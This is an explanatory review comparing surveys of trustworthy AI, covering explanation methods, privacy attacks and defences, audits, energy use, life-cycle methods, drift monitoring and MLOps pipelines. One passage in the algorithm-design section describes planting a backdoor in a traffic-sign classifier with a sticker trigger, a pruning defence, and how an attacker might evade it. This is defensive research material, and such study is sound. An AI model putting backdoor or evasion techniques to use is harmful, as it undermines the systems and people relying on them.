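The model to be explained is f, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g approximates f, with π giving more weight to inputs close to x, the case being explained. Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME therefore looks for a simple model that approximates f near x.

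To explain how a model classified a text, LIME deletes words at random and has the model classify each shortened version. It then fits a weighted sum of at most K words to the results, counting versions that resemble the original more heavily. Each word's weight indicates how strongly it pushed the model towards its answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Relying on these words didn't lower the model's test accuracy, presumably because the test posts had the same pattern.

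LIME can't explain every prediction. Highlighting regions of a photograph won't show that a model labelled it "retro" because of its overall sepia colour. A model may also behave so irregularly around the input x that no weighted sum approximates it well, though LIME can estimate how good the approximation is.

The survey gives a formula for counterfactual explanations that balances the distance between the new prediction and the desired one against the distance between the altered input and the original.

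None of these formulas measures whether people understand the explanation. LIME uses the number of words as a proxy, but a short explanation can be as hard to understand as a long one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no correct explanation to compare with, so researchers rely on people's opinions, which are subjective and slow to collect.

### Privacy

A trained model can reveal information about its training data even if nobody publishes the data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker finds out whether a person's record was in the training set, which is sensitive if the set consists of, say, patients with one disease. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs inputs from the model's outputs. Researchers have recovered images of faces from a face-recognition model this way. Attackers can also infer general properties of the training data, or copy the model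 itself by sending it many queries.

Liu and colleagues describe three families of defences: confidential computing, federated learning and differential privacy. Confidential computing protects data while a computer processes it, using isolated hardware, calculations on encrypted data, or protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

In federated learning, the data stay where they are and the model travels. One round has four steps:

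1. A central server selects some of the available devices or institutions.
2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each of them trains the model on its own data.
4. They return their updated models, and the server combines them into a new one.

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 200 and 700 patients return the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for one of the model's parameters. If the server weights them by number of patients, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.43. The process repeats until the model is good enough. This method works less well when the participants' data differ greatly, as hospitals' data often do.

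Federated learning can expose training data even though the data stay local. Liu and colleagues cite work in which researchers perfectly recovered training inputs from the gradients that participants share in distributed training. Federated learning therefore needs additional protection, such as encrypting the individual updates or adding noise.

Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee about what noise achieves. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

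Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one person's record can hardly change the probability of any result, so the result reveals little about that person. The parameter ε limits how much the probability may change, and δ adds a small margin to that limit. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called ε-differential privacy.

Randomised response is one of the simplest methods the survey lists. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide whether they say yes or no. Someone who has evaded tax says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. A yes is only weak evidence that someone evaded tax, but the researcher can still estimate the share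 of evaders. If *p* is the true share, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so 350 yes answers suggest that *p* is about 20%.

For neural networks, the usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed maximum length, combines the gradients of a batch and adds random noise before adjusting the model. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that the noise is proportional to this maximum, so it can mask the contribution of any single example. Calculating a separate gradient for each example is the slowest part of the method. Liu and colleagues mention DP-SGD only briefly, but *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) still describes it as the standard technique for deep learning, with the same trade-off between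 privacy and usefulness.

The definition does not specify how small ε must be. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.1. At ε = 10, the factor is more than 22,000. A company could truthfully call a system with either value differentially private, so the label means little unless ε is also reported. The definition also does not cover whether the company should have collected the data.

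### Accountability and auditability

Liu and colleagues understand accountability mainly as a clear division of responsibility and give no formula for it. They assign duties to five roles. Designers make the system as transparent as possible and disclose its risks. Decision-makers choose whether to build or adopt it. Deployers install it according to the instructions, auditors assess it, and end users follow the guidelines and report problems.

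This list has no role for people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as rejected loan applicants. Liu and colleagues also don't say which of the five roles should compensate someone the system has harmed.

Liu and colleagues treat audits as the main way to secure accountability. External auditors are independent, but they often cannot see the training data or the code, and they usually start work after the system is in use, when it may already have done harm. Internal auditors have better access and can stop a release, but they work for the organisation they are judging. Liu and colleagues recommend using both and repeating audits regularly, because a system's data and surroundings change.

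Their example of an internal audit is SMACTR, which Kaur and colleagues also describe. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out the documents that auditors must produce at each of the framework's five stages. For the skin-lesion model, the auditors might first establish which patients the model is for (scoping) and who is responsible for each part of the work (mapping). They would then gather the records on the photographs (artifact collection), measure accuracy separately for each skin tone (testing) and decide whether the risk is acceptable (reflection). The paper demonstrates the framework on an invented company, so it shows how an audit might run but doesn't test whether audits prevent harm.

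For audit tools, Liu and colleagues refer readers to the software for the other five dimensions. This makes sense for the testing stage, but a fairness toolkit cannot establish who is responsible for a bad result.

### Environmental well-being

Liu and colleagues cover only the environmental part of the European requirement of societal and environmental well-being. They concentrate on energy use and the resulting carbon emissions, and do not discuss water use, mining or discarded hardware.

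The first remedy Liu and colleagues describe is model compression. Pruning removes weights or units from a trained model, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. Other methods replace a large table of weights with smaller ones or use the same weights in several places. They discuss compression only as a way to save storage and energy at an acceptable loss of performance, and do not discuss its effects on fairness or robustness. The survey also covers chips built for neural networks and ways to design models under an energy limit, for instance by pruning the layer that uses the most energy first.

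Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, show how to calculate the emissions from training:

energy in kWh = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions in tonnes = energy in kWh × kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the extra energy a data centre needs for things like cooling. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 for 14.8 days on 10,000 processors that drew 330 watts each, with a PUE of 1.10. That gives about 1,290,000 kWh. At 0.429 kg of emissions per kWh, the total is about 553 tonnes, roughly three times the emissions of a passenger jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York.

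Estimates without such details can be badly wrong, as an example in the survey shows. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues reproduce a 2019 table that puts one architecture search, in which a program tries many possible designs for a model, at 626,155 pounds of CO₂ equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. They describe this figure as the emissions from training and fine-tuning a large model, but the same table gives only 192 pounds for training that model once. The estimate for the search was also 88 times too high. Patterson and colleagues had already reported in April 2021 that the researchers who ran the search used a small substitute task and an efficient data centre, and that the actual emissions were 3.2 tonnes instead of 284.

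The survey's figures are all for developing models, but companies may use more energy running them. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker NVIDIA that running models makes up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps caused 0.03 grams of CO₂-equivalent emissions and used 0.26 millilitres of water. Emissions per prompt had fallen by a factor of 44 in a year, but total emissions would still have risen if people had sent more than 44 times as many prompts.

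### What a measurement leaves out

Liu and colleagues leave human agency and oversight to future work. They consider it as important as their six dimensions but say the literature on it is limited, "especially for computational methods". A team that used the six dimensions as a checklist could therefore release a system that nobody has the authority to switch off. Kaur and colleagues had called human agency and oversight the most important property in their shorter review.

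Researchers also narrow requirements when they turn them into formulas. Robustness becomes resistance to small changes in an image, and fairness becomes a comparison of rates between groups. Hardt and colleagues prove that such comparisons can miss differences in cause. Two situations can have identical statistics on decisions, outcomes and groups, yet people might reasonably call one fair and the other unfair because their causes differ. Someone also has to choose the groups, the value of ε and how heavily to weigh each type of error, and these choices can matter more than the algorithm.

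The best argument for the computational approach is that measurable claims can be tested and corrected, which rarely happens with vague principles. A bank can say for years that it treats everyone fairly without anyone being able to refute it, but if it claims an approval ratio above 0.8, a regulator with the records can show that the ratio is 0.75. Researchers have refuted measurable claims in several of the fields the survey covers, for instance by breaking supposedly reliable attack detectors and correcting the estimate for the architecture search.

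Human oversight is also easier to measure than the survey suggests, as the mammogram experiment showed by using deliberately wrong advice. No algorithm can supply good oversight, but a hospital could test its own staff the same way before relying on them to catch a system's mistakes.

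## How does the life-cycle survey assign methods to stages?

Researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com wrote *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (Li, Qi and colleagues; preprint 2021, journal version 2023) as a guide for people who build AI products. The survey divides a product's life cycle into five stages (data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management) and lists what a team can do at each to make the product more trustworthy.

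*Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023), which also goes through the life cycle step by step, reports that practitioners often find frameworks for trustworthy AI too general and abstract to be useful. A developer who reads that a system should be fair still doesn't know whether to change the data, the training or the final decisions. Practitioners therefore had reason to want a guide that assigns methods to stages.

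Li and colleagues argue that a breach of trust at any stage can undermine the trustworthiness of the whole system. A team also has to work on each requirement at more than one stage. Robustness, for example, requires clean training data, robust algorithms, monitoring for anomalies and risk audits.

The survey doesn't test this argument, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose each of the five stages has a 95% chance of introducing no serious fault, independently of the others (the figures are invented). The chance that all five go well is then 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%, so almost one system in four would have a serious fault. But stages can make up for one another. If testing and monitoring catch two-thirds of the faulty systems before anyone is harmed, only about 8% of all systems would have a serious fault that isn't caught in time. Several of the survey's methods, such as fallback plans, exist because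 earlier stages sometimes fail.

### The eight requirements

| Requirement | Meaning in the survey |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The system copes with execution errors, faulty inputs and unfamiliar data |
| Generalisation | The model learns enough from limited data to predict well on data it has not seen |
| Explainability | People can understand how the model makes a decision |
| Transparency | The developer discloses information about the system's whole life cycle |
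| Reproducibility | Others can repeat the computations and check the results |
| Fairness | Biases do not lead to unfair treatment of groups or individuals |
| Privacy protection | Nobody makes unauthorised use of data that can identify a person or household |
| Accountability | The people behind the system can justify its design, implementation and operation |

Li and colleagues include generalisation, though they acknowledge that lists of this kind rarely do. They include it partly because a model that only works on familiar data is unreliable, and partly because a company may not be able to afford to deploy a system in a new market if it has to collect and label new data for each one. Generalisation overlaps with robustness, since both cover unfamiliar data. The skin-lesion model from the earlier example, which did badly on dark skin, would fail on generalisation, robustness and fairness.

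Reproducibility comes in degrees. At the lowest, someone runs the same code on the same data and gets the same result. At a higher degree, they get it with different code or data, which helps show what the result depends on. Reproducibility makes it easier for others to find a vulnerability or a bias, but it doesn't make a system better, since a biased model can be perfectly reproducible.

Li and colleagues treat accountability as the overall justification that a system meets the other seven requirements, so a team can't assess it separately.

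### Data preparation and algorithm design

To reduce bias in the data, a team can change which examples it collects or who labels them. Li and colleagues point out that a dataset that mirrors the user population may still be unfair. For example, speech recognition is harder for rare accents because there are few recordings of them and the usual statistical methods favour the majority. Most people also struggle to understand an accent they seldom hear, so the team needs annotators who know it.

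Data provenance is a record of where data came from and how the team processed them. It helps with transparency, reproducibility and accountability, and can help trace malicious examples. For the skin-lesion model, such a record might have shown which clinics supplied the photographs and therefore which patients were missing.

Anonymisation changes data so that nobody can recover the private information in them. Deleting names isn't enough. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 15 demographic attributes, which might include age and postcode, made 99% of the participants unique. Anyone who knew these facts about a person from another source could find that person's record. The survey also assigns differential privacy, which limits what a result reveals about any one record, to this stage.

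For the algorithm-design stage, Li and colleagues list mostly the same methods as the computational survey, including adversarial training, explanation methods, federated learning and the three kinds of fairness correction. They add methods for generalisation, such as early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the peculiarities of its training examples too closely.

The survey also describes a defence against backdoors. An attacker might add training photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model then works normally unless an image contains the sticker. The neurons that respond to the sticker are usually inactive on clean images, so the developer can remove neurons that are inactive on those images. An attacker who expects this could try to make the backdoor use neurons that ordinary images also activate. Li and colleagues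 describe a similar arms race in adversarial training, where new attacks defeated the conventional version and later attacks defeated its improved successor.

### Development

Li and colleagues complain that AI developers sometimes neglect ordinary software engineering, which saves time at first but takes more time later. The development stage in their survey therefore consists mostly of ways to test a system before release.

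Metamorphic testing, which the human-centred survey also covers, is one of the most practical. For a car's steering system, the rule that a harmless change to the input should barely affect the output might be:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ t

Here x is a photograph of the road, f(x) is the steering angle the system chooses, T is a change such as added rain, and t is the largest acceptable difference in steering angle. Suppose t is 2 degrees and the system steers 5 degrees to the right on a sunny photograph. It passes if it steers 6 degrees to the right on the rainy version, and fails if it steers 14 degrees to the right on a snowy version. The tester can find this fault without knowing the correct angle.

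But the system could be wrong both times. The survey describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2018), who used a generative model to turn daylight road scenes into rainy ones and reused the original annotations as the correct answers. If the annotation in the example were 12 degrees, both 5 and 6 would count as errors. Each labelled photograph can provide many tests, which saves a lot of labelling.

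The method depends on a good rule. Rain doesn't change where the road goes, but the car should drive more slowly in it, so a tester who required the same speed in both photographs would penalise a cautious system. The artificial rain may also look different from real rain.

Another test measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. It copies a measure from ordinary software testing, which counts how many of a program's branches the tests have run. If 10,000 sunny photographs activate 620 of 1,000 neurons, 380 remain untried. But activating a neuron once doesn't show that it works properly.

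Benchmarks compare systems on fixed datasets, and some cover explanations. In one, people marked the words that made them consider a text hateful, and researchers checked whether a model's explanation highlighted the same words. A good match makes the explanation plausible to readers, but the model could have reached its answer in another way.

A fixed dataset can't show how a car handles traffic that responds to it, so developers also use simulators. They can then test the software on the actual hardware in a simulated environment, and finally on a track with dummy obstacles. Each step is more realistic than the last, and presumably slower and more expensive.

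Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a property. Li and colleagues list it under development in their tables but discuss it under algorithm design, together with certified robustness, so the assignment of methods to stages is partly a matter of convenience.

### Deployment

Li and colleagues recommend monitoring AI systems after release for attacks, misuse and data drift. Cloud service providers, for example, watch for customers who use face recognition for unauthorised surveillance.

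Data drift is a change in the data a system receives. The survey gives it only a sentence, but later work covers it in much more detail. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a systematic review of 44 studies, explains that drift is easy to miss because a model's accuracy can fall while processor load, memory use and other standard measures stay normal.

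A common check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares one feature of the data before and after release:

KS = max over x of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

F₀(x) is the share of the original data with a value of at most x, and F₁(x) is the same share of the recent data. KS ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains the model when the 30-day KS value exceeds 0.20.

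In the skin-lesion example, 5% of the company's photographs showed dark skin, while 40% of the clinic's patients had dark skin. For a feature with only two values, KS is the difference between the shares, which is 0.35 here. A monitor with the 0.20 threshold would have raised an alarm if someone had recorded skin tone.

Now suppose only 20% of the patients have dark skin. KS is 0.15 and there is no alarm, but the model is still right on only 60% of the patients with dark skin, and its overall accuracy has fallen from 90.4% to 85.6%. The threshold limits how much the data may change, but it doesn't limit how much harm the change may do.

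Some drift doesn't appear in the inputs. If interest rates rise, a model that estimates house prices may receive data on the same kinds of houses as before while their prices fall. To notice this, a team has to compare predictions with actual results, which may come late or never. In a medical example from Nirujan and colleagues, a system warns of a complication, doctors treat the patient and the complication doesn't occur, so nobody learns whether the warning was right.

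One partial solution in their review comes from Coombs and colleagues, who monitor imaging systems at several healthcare facilities. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and the monitoring system compares it with the imaging system's output. Local staff then inspect the cases where the two disagree, although the extracted diagnosis may itself be wrong.

No single drift measure suits every system. Lewis and colleagues, also in the review, add artificial drift before release and check which measures best track the loss of accuracy. That seems a better way to set a threshold than copying one from another project. If a badly set monitor raises many useless alarms, people may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

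Li and colleagues recommend human intervention when monitoring finds a problem. Developers can also compare the person's decisions with the system's to produce training data. If the system still fails, a fail-safe mechanism limits the harm, for example by landing a drone or stopping a car. The fallback needs testing too, because whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. The survey also covers hardware security at this stage.

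### Management

The last stage consists of documentation, auditing and cooperation between organisations. Li and colleagues want companies to share incident reports, for instance through the public AI Incident Database, so that others can avoid the same failures. Sharing could be especially useful for failures that a single company might see once in ten years, although companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet about them.

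Li and colleagues list management after deployment, though they rightly say it should apply throughout the life cycle. This matters for documentation because, as Nirujan and colleagues report, documents written by hand after development quickly become outdated as the data, code and settings change. A team that followed the survey's order literally would start documenting after some of the information had been lost. Nirujan and colleagues describe a tool by Bhat and colleagues that prompts developers to document a model while they are programming it.

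### The look-up table

Li and colleagues condense the methods into a look-up table of requirements against stages. Two of its rows look roughly like this:

| Stage | Robustness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Anomaly detection | Data provenance |
| Algorithm design | Adversarial training and regularisation, defences against poisoning | (empty) |
| Development | Metamorphic and neuron-coverage testing, benchmarks, simulation, formal verification | (empty) |
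| Deployment | Attack monitoring, human intervention, fallback plans, protected hardware | User interface, human intervention |
| Management | Auditing, joint research, cooperation on regulation | Documentation, auditing, incident sharing, joint research, cooperation on regulation |

A team can read the table by requirement or by stage. For example, an engineer responsible for robustness can see what to plan for at each stage, and a team about to deploy can see which requirements it can still improve.

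A team can still work on transparency while it designs and tests a model, even though those cells are empty. It could record why it chose the model, which settings it tried and which tests failed. Li and colleagues say that transparency covers the entire life cycle. The reproducibility row is also empty under algorithm design, yet they write that reproducing a model depends on its code, software and hardware.

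An empty cell also doesn't show that no research exists. Li and colleagues don't describe a systematic literature search, and their text sometimes makes connections that the table leaves out. For example, they write that data provenance can reduce poisoning and so improve robustness, but provenance is missing from the robustness row. The empty cells do suggest that in 2021 and 2022 they had no distinct, named technique to offer there. This is plausible for transparency, since disclosure mostly requires writing things down and being willing to publish them.

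Some methods in the table may be less effective than their inclusion suggests. The robustness row includes anomaly detection, which Li and colleagues say still has limited success with complex data such as images. Auditing, human intervention, joint research and cooperation on regulation appear in every row, so they don't help a reader tell the requirements apart. It isn't clear, for example, how human intervention protects privacy. The table also has a ninth row, value alignment, which isn't one of the eight requirements the survey defines.

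### TrustAIOps

Li and colleagues propose that teams repeat the stages in a continuous workflow called TrustAIOps, which builds on two existing practices. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it work closely together, and automated tests let them release small changes often. Machine-learning operations (MLOps) extends this to data, training and validation. When the data change, for instance, an MLOps system can automatically retrain the model, test it and store the new version with a record of how it was made.

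TrustAIOps adds trustworthiness requirements to this routine. Engineers, safety specialists and lawyers work together and agree on principles. They keep careful records of data, code, models and manuals, and feedback loops connect all five stages.

Li and colleagues write that these loops should connect and improve the stages, but they do not specify which observation should lead to which change. The survey gives a few examples elsewhere. In one, a system's operators report a new kind of attack to the manufacturer, who upgrades the system's defences. In another, interventions by human drivers become training data.

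It matters which stage the feedback goes to. If the clinic's monitor detects more patients with dark skin, the feedback has to go all the way back to data preparation, and someone has to pay for new data. The obvious automatic response, retraining the model, would change little if it used the old photographs, and the clinic's new photographs can't be used for training until doctors have confirmed the diagnoses. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) makes the related criticism that the field's classifications rarely describe the handovers that turn good intentions into tested evidence, which encourages people to tick boxes.

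### Attempts to build the workflow

Several later frameworks share the idea. *AI Application Operations* (2026) matches the European requirements with operational mechanisms, such as letting a system defer a decision to a person. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) reviews similar practices for transport. Some teams have also built parts of such a workflow.

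Billeter, Denzel and colleagues (2024), in *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI*, cite the life-cycle survey and note that real-world evaluations of existing approaches are scarce. They built a system for computer-vision models from open-source tools. A change to a model's code starts training and explanation. A change to the data starts data preparation, which also produces noisy test images, and then retraining and evaluation. The system keeps models that do badly out of production.

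Their system covers only reliability and transparency, and only the stages from data to model evaluation, so it gets no feedback from real users. They write that consistent use of the loops makes trustworthiness increase continuously and automatically, but they report no measurements of this. They acknowledge that many explanation methods need a person to interpret the result, which an automatic loop can't do.

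Hossain and colleagues go further towards deployment. Their pipeline blocks a model if the share of positive predictions, the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate differs by more than 0.05 between men and women. They tested it on public heart-disease data. In their main experiment, a correction for bias reduced the difference in positive predictions from 0.31 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

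This evidence is weaker than it seems. The abstract mentions results "in production", but the paper describes a 30-day simulation in which drift never exceeded the threshold, so it didn't test retraining in response to drift. The main dataset has 303 patients, and the team set aside a fifth of them, about 60, for the fairness check. If 20 of these are women, changing one woman's prediction moves the women's rate by 5 percentage points, which is the whole margin.

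The measure is questionable too. Before the correction, the model's error rates were the same for men and women, so the difference of 0.31 must have come from the patients themselves, with heart disease more common in one sex. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because even a perfect model violates it when groups really differ. After the correction, the error rates differed by up to 0.03, so a doctor might well prefer the uncorrected model, which the pipeline rejected.

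The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If the disease is that much more common in one sex and the error rates are nearly equal, a model can only reduce the difference to 0.04 by becoming much worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, and it could then hardly be right 86% of the time.

The wider literature has similar gaps. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes among their 44 studies but fewer long-term tests in real use. The mechanisms in these studies rarely connect monitoring, records, human responsibility and evidence of compliance in a closed loop. The imaging project by Coombs and colleagues is an exception because it feeds experts' findings back into monitoring. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so the selection involved a lot of judgement. Their agreement on full texts was 0.28, where 0 means no better than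 chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Everyday practice seems to lag further behind. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study by Foalem and colleagues, who analysed 85 open-source projects that use tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged ordinary technical information and rarely recorded fairness results. Without those records, a team can't tell whether fairness has got worse since release.

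When a workflow spans several companies, they also have to trust one another's records. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) reviews a cryptographic solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a supplier show that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the secret information in it. For example, a hospital could check that an answer came from the model the supplier declared without seeing the model's weights. Most of the research is about checking a finished model in this way, and less of it covers data preparation and training. The review mentions one proposal that covers the entire process, but nobody had yet implemented it. A zero-knowledge proof would also not show whether the declared model is any good.

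### Choosing among the methods

The survey is most useful for finding what a team has forgotten. Engineers who think of robustness as a property of the model will see that they also need a fallback plan. Li and colleagues give references for nearly every method, and their case studies show how the stages fit together. A self-driving car, for instance, combines several kinds of sensor, is tested in simulation, has a fallback plan and carries a recorder like an aircraft's.

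The survey's table gives much less help with choosing among methods. A small company with time for three of the robustness methods can't tell from it which three prevent the most harm, what they cost or which ones make others unnecessary. *AI Assessment in Practice* reports that regulations and technical standards don't give clear instructions on methods either. The project behind that paper identified 95 technical methods for assessing AI models, which improves coverage but gives a developer even more to choose from.

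Some of the methods conflict, so using all of them isn't safe. Li and colleagues cite research in which adversarial robustness and fairness harmed each other during training. Detailed disclosure can also expose private data. Li and colleagues warn that improving each requirement separately doesn't guarantee a more trustworthy system, but the look-up table doesn't mark the conflicts. A team that worked through the table cell by cell could make its product worse without noticing, unless it retested every requirement after each change.

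Li and colleagues also admit that their approach may slow development and raise costs, and ask companies to think of the long-term benefits. Without figures, that argument will persuade few managers. Matching the effort to the risk may be more workable. Eraganeni and colleagues, as described in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, propose stricter checks and human approval for high-risk models and a lighter procedure for the rest. Even so, Nirujan and colleagues find little guidance on which controls a project should have at each level of maturity.

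## How do the requirements and stages compare across surveys?

The surveys cover mostly the same requirements, although some words mean different things in different surveys. They differ more in how they divide the life cycle, and most start it after the decision to build the system. A team that wants to combine Li and colleagues' look-up table with material from another survey therefore has to check that both use the same requirements and stages.

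### The requirements side by side

The table sets the requirements of four surveys against the seven in the European guidelines.

| European requirement | Kaur and colleagues (2022) | Liu and colleagues (2022) | Li and colleagues (2023) | Kowald and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | (a method, not a requirement) | (left to future work) | (a method, not a requirement) | Human agency and oversight |
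| Technical robustness and safety | Reliability | Safety and robustness | Robustness, generalisation, reproducibility | Robustness and accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy (in some lists) | Privacy | Privacy protection | Privacy and security |
| Transparency | Explainability | Explainability | Explainability, transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination |
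| Societal and environmental well-being | (none) | Environmental well-being | (none) | (a foundation, not a requirement) |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability and auditability | Accountability | Accountability |
| (no European counterpart) | Acceptance | (none) | (none) | (none) |

All four lists contain fairness, explainability, accountability and some form of robustness. Privacy is probably common to all four too, but descriptions of the list in Kaur and colleagues' survey differ. Kaur and colleagues name reliability in their abstract and mention privacy only among the keywords. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* gives their five requirements with privacy in place of reliability. The related dissertation on explainability and acceptance describes what appears to be the same survey, but lists fairness, accountability, privacy, acceptance,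 and verification and validation. Given this much variation in descriptions of one survey, small differences between two surveys may mean little.

In *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) propose almost the same core, with four properties: fairness, explainability, auditability, and safety and security, which includes privacy. They then checked for these properties in 32 policy frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations had published between 2016 and 2019. According to their table, 31 mention auditability, 30 fairness, 29 explainability and 28 safety. These are clearly common concerns, but this check couldn't show whether four properties are enough, because Toreini and colleagues looked only for the ones they had already chosen.

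They also match their four properties with eight qualities that an earlier review found in such frameworks. They link one of the eight, human control of technology, only to explainability, and only weakly. They link another, professional responsibility, to none of the four.

This helps explain why human agency is so often missing. Liu and colleagues left it to future work because there were few computational methods for it, and other authors who organise a survey around techniques have the same reason to leave it out. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observe that much of the field's effort has gone into algorithms for principles that suit mathematical treatment, such as privacy and fairness. In *Survey of Trustworthy AI*, Wu, Li and Bouvry (2023) list the lack of meaningful human control as one of nine reasons why it is hard to know how far to trust an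 AI system, but they do not include human control in their ten dimensions of trustworthy AI. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two conferences on AI and ethics and still found that researchers had paid less attention to how AI systems and society affect each other.

### Requirements that only some surveys list

Kowald and colleagues derive their six requirements from the four European principles. Human agency and oversight comes from respect for autonomy, fairness and non-discrimination from the principle of fairness, and transparency and explainability from explicability. The other three come from prevention of harm.

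Kowald and colleagues define human agency as people staying in control of the important parts of their lives. Oversight is narrower and means that people supervise an AI system and can intervene. Oversight can protect agency but doesn't guarantee it, since the operators of a recommendation service could supervise it closely while the service manipulates its users. Kowald and colleagues also adopt a scale with four degrees of human involvement.

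| Arrangement | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | Decide when and how to use the system, with its wider effects in mind | A regulator sets rules for AI in healthcare |
| Human-in-the-loop | Intervene in the system's decisions | A physician reviews a suggested diagnosis |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitor the system and step in if necessary | A remote operator takes over a vehicle in an emergency |
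| Human-out-of-the-loop | Do not intervene | Machines assemble car parts |

The three forms of oversight in Kaur and colleagues' shorter review (approving a decision, reviewing it afterwards and stopping the system) all apply to a system already in use. Human-in-command also covers the decision whether to use one.

The European expert group already included accuracy and reproducible results under technical robustness and safety. Li and colleagues therefore mainly give generalisation and reproducibility more attention, rather than adding them to the European list. Wu and colleagues do the same by making each a separate dimension.

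Only Liu and colleagues make environmental well-being a main requirement, although Wu and colleagues include sustainability. Kowald and colleagues call environmental well-being one of several overarching aspects that underpin their six requirements. They define each of the six, describe methods to establish and evaluate it, and discuss open problems, but they don't do this for the overarching aspects. Their review therefore has a section on measuring robustness but none on measuring energy use.

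Like Kaur and colleagues, Alzubaidi (2023) lists acceptance in *Towards Risk-Free Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. But acceptance fits poorly into other classifications. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* compares the literature using a taxonomy of eight characteristics, based on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It places Kaur and colleagues' survey under five of the eight, none of which covers acceptance.

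### Words with more than one meaning

Li et al. separate explainability (how a model decides) from transparency (disclosure about the whole system). Kowald et al. and Wu et al. combine the two, and the European expert group puts explanations under transparency.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a survey as a checklist. The company with the skin-lesion model could publish the sources of its photographs and the model's accuracy for each skin tone, yet be unable to explain any diagnosis. Or it could highlight the suspicious area in every photograph but keep its data and test results secret. It could claim to meet a combined requirement either way, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would probably learn more from the test results.

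Reproducibility also has two meanings. In Kaur and colleagues' shorter review, it means that a system makes the same decision whenever it gets the same input under the same conditions. Li and colleagues use it to mean that other people can repeat the work that produced the system. A model may give the same answer to the same photograph every time even though nobody outside the company could rebuild it. Li and colleagues mention GPT-3 and BERT as language models that would be hard for others to reproduce, because doing so takes specially collected data, large computing clusters and a lot of practical knowledge.

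Attacks on models appear under different headings in different surveys. Liu and colleagues cover the planting of false examples in training data under robustness, as do Li and colleagues. Kowald and colleagues include preventing malicious attacks on models in their definition of privacy and security. A reader who compares only the chapters on robustness could wrongly conclude that one survey covers attacks and another neglects them.

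### The stages side by side

The next table compares five stage models. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* adapts one of them, the machine-learning life cycle of Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021). Another comes from *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 220 tools for governing AI.

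| Step | Toreini and colleagues | Ashmore and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Kowald and colleagues | Kuehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worthwhile | (none) | (none) | (none) | (none) | Value proposition |
| Defining the problem | (none) | (none) | (none) | Design | Problem formulation |
| Data | Data collection, data preparation, feature engineering | Data management | Data preparation | Design | Data collection, data processing |
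| Building the model | Training | Model learning | Algorithm design | Development | Statistical modelling |
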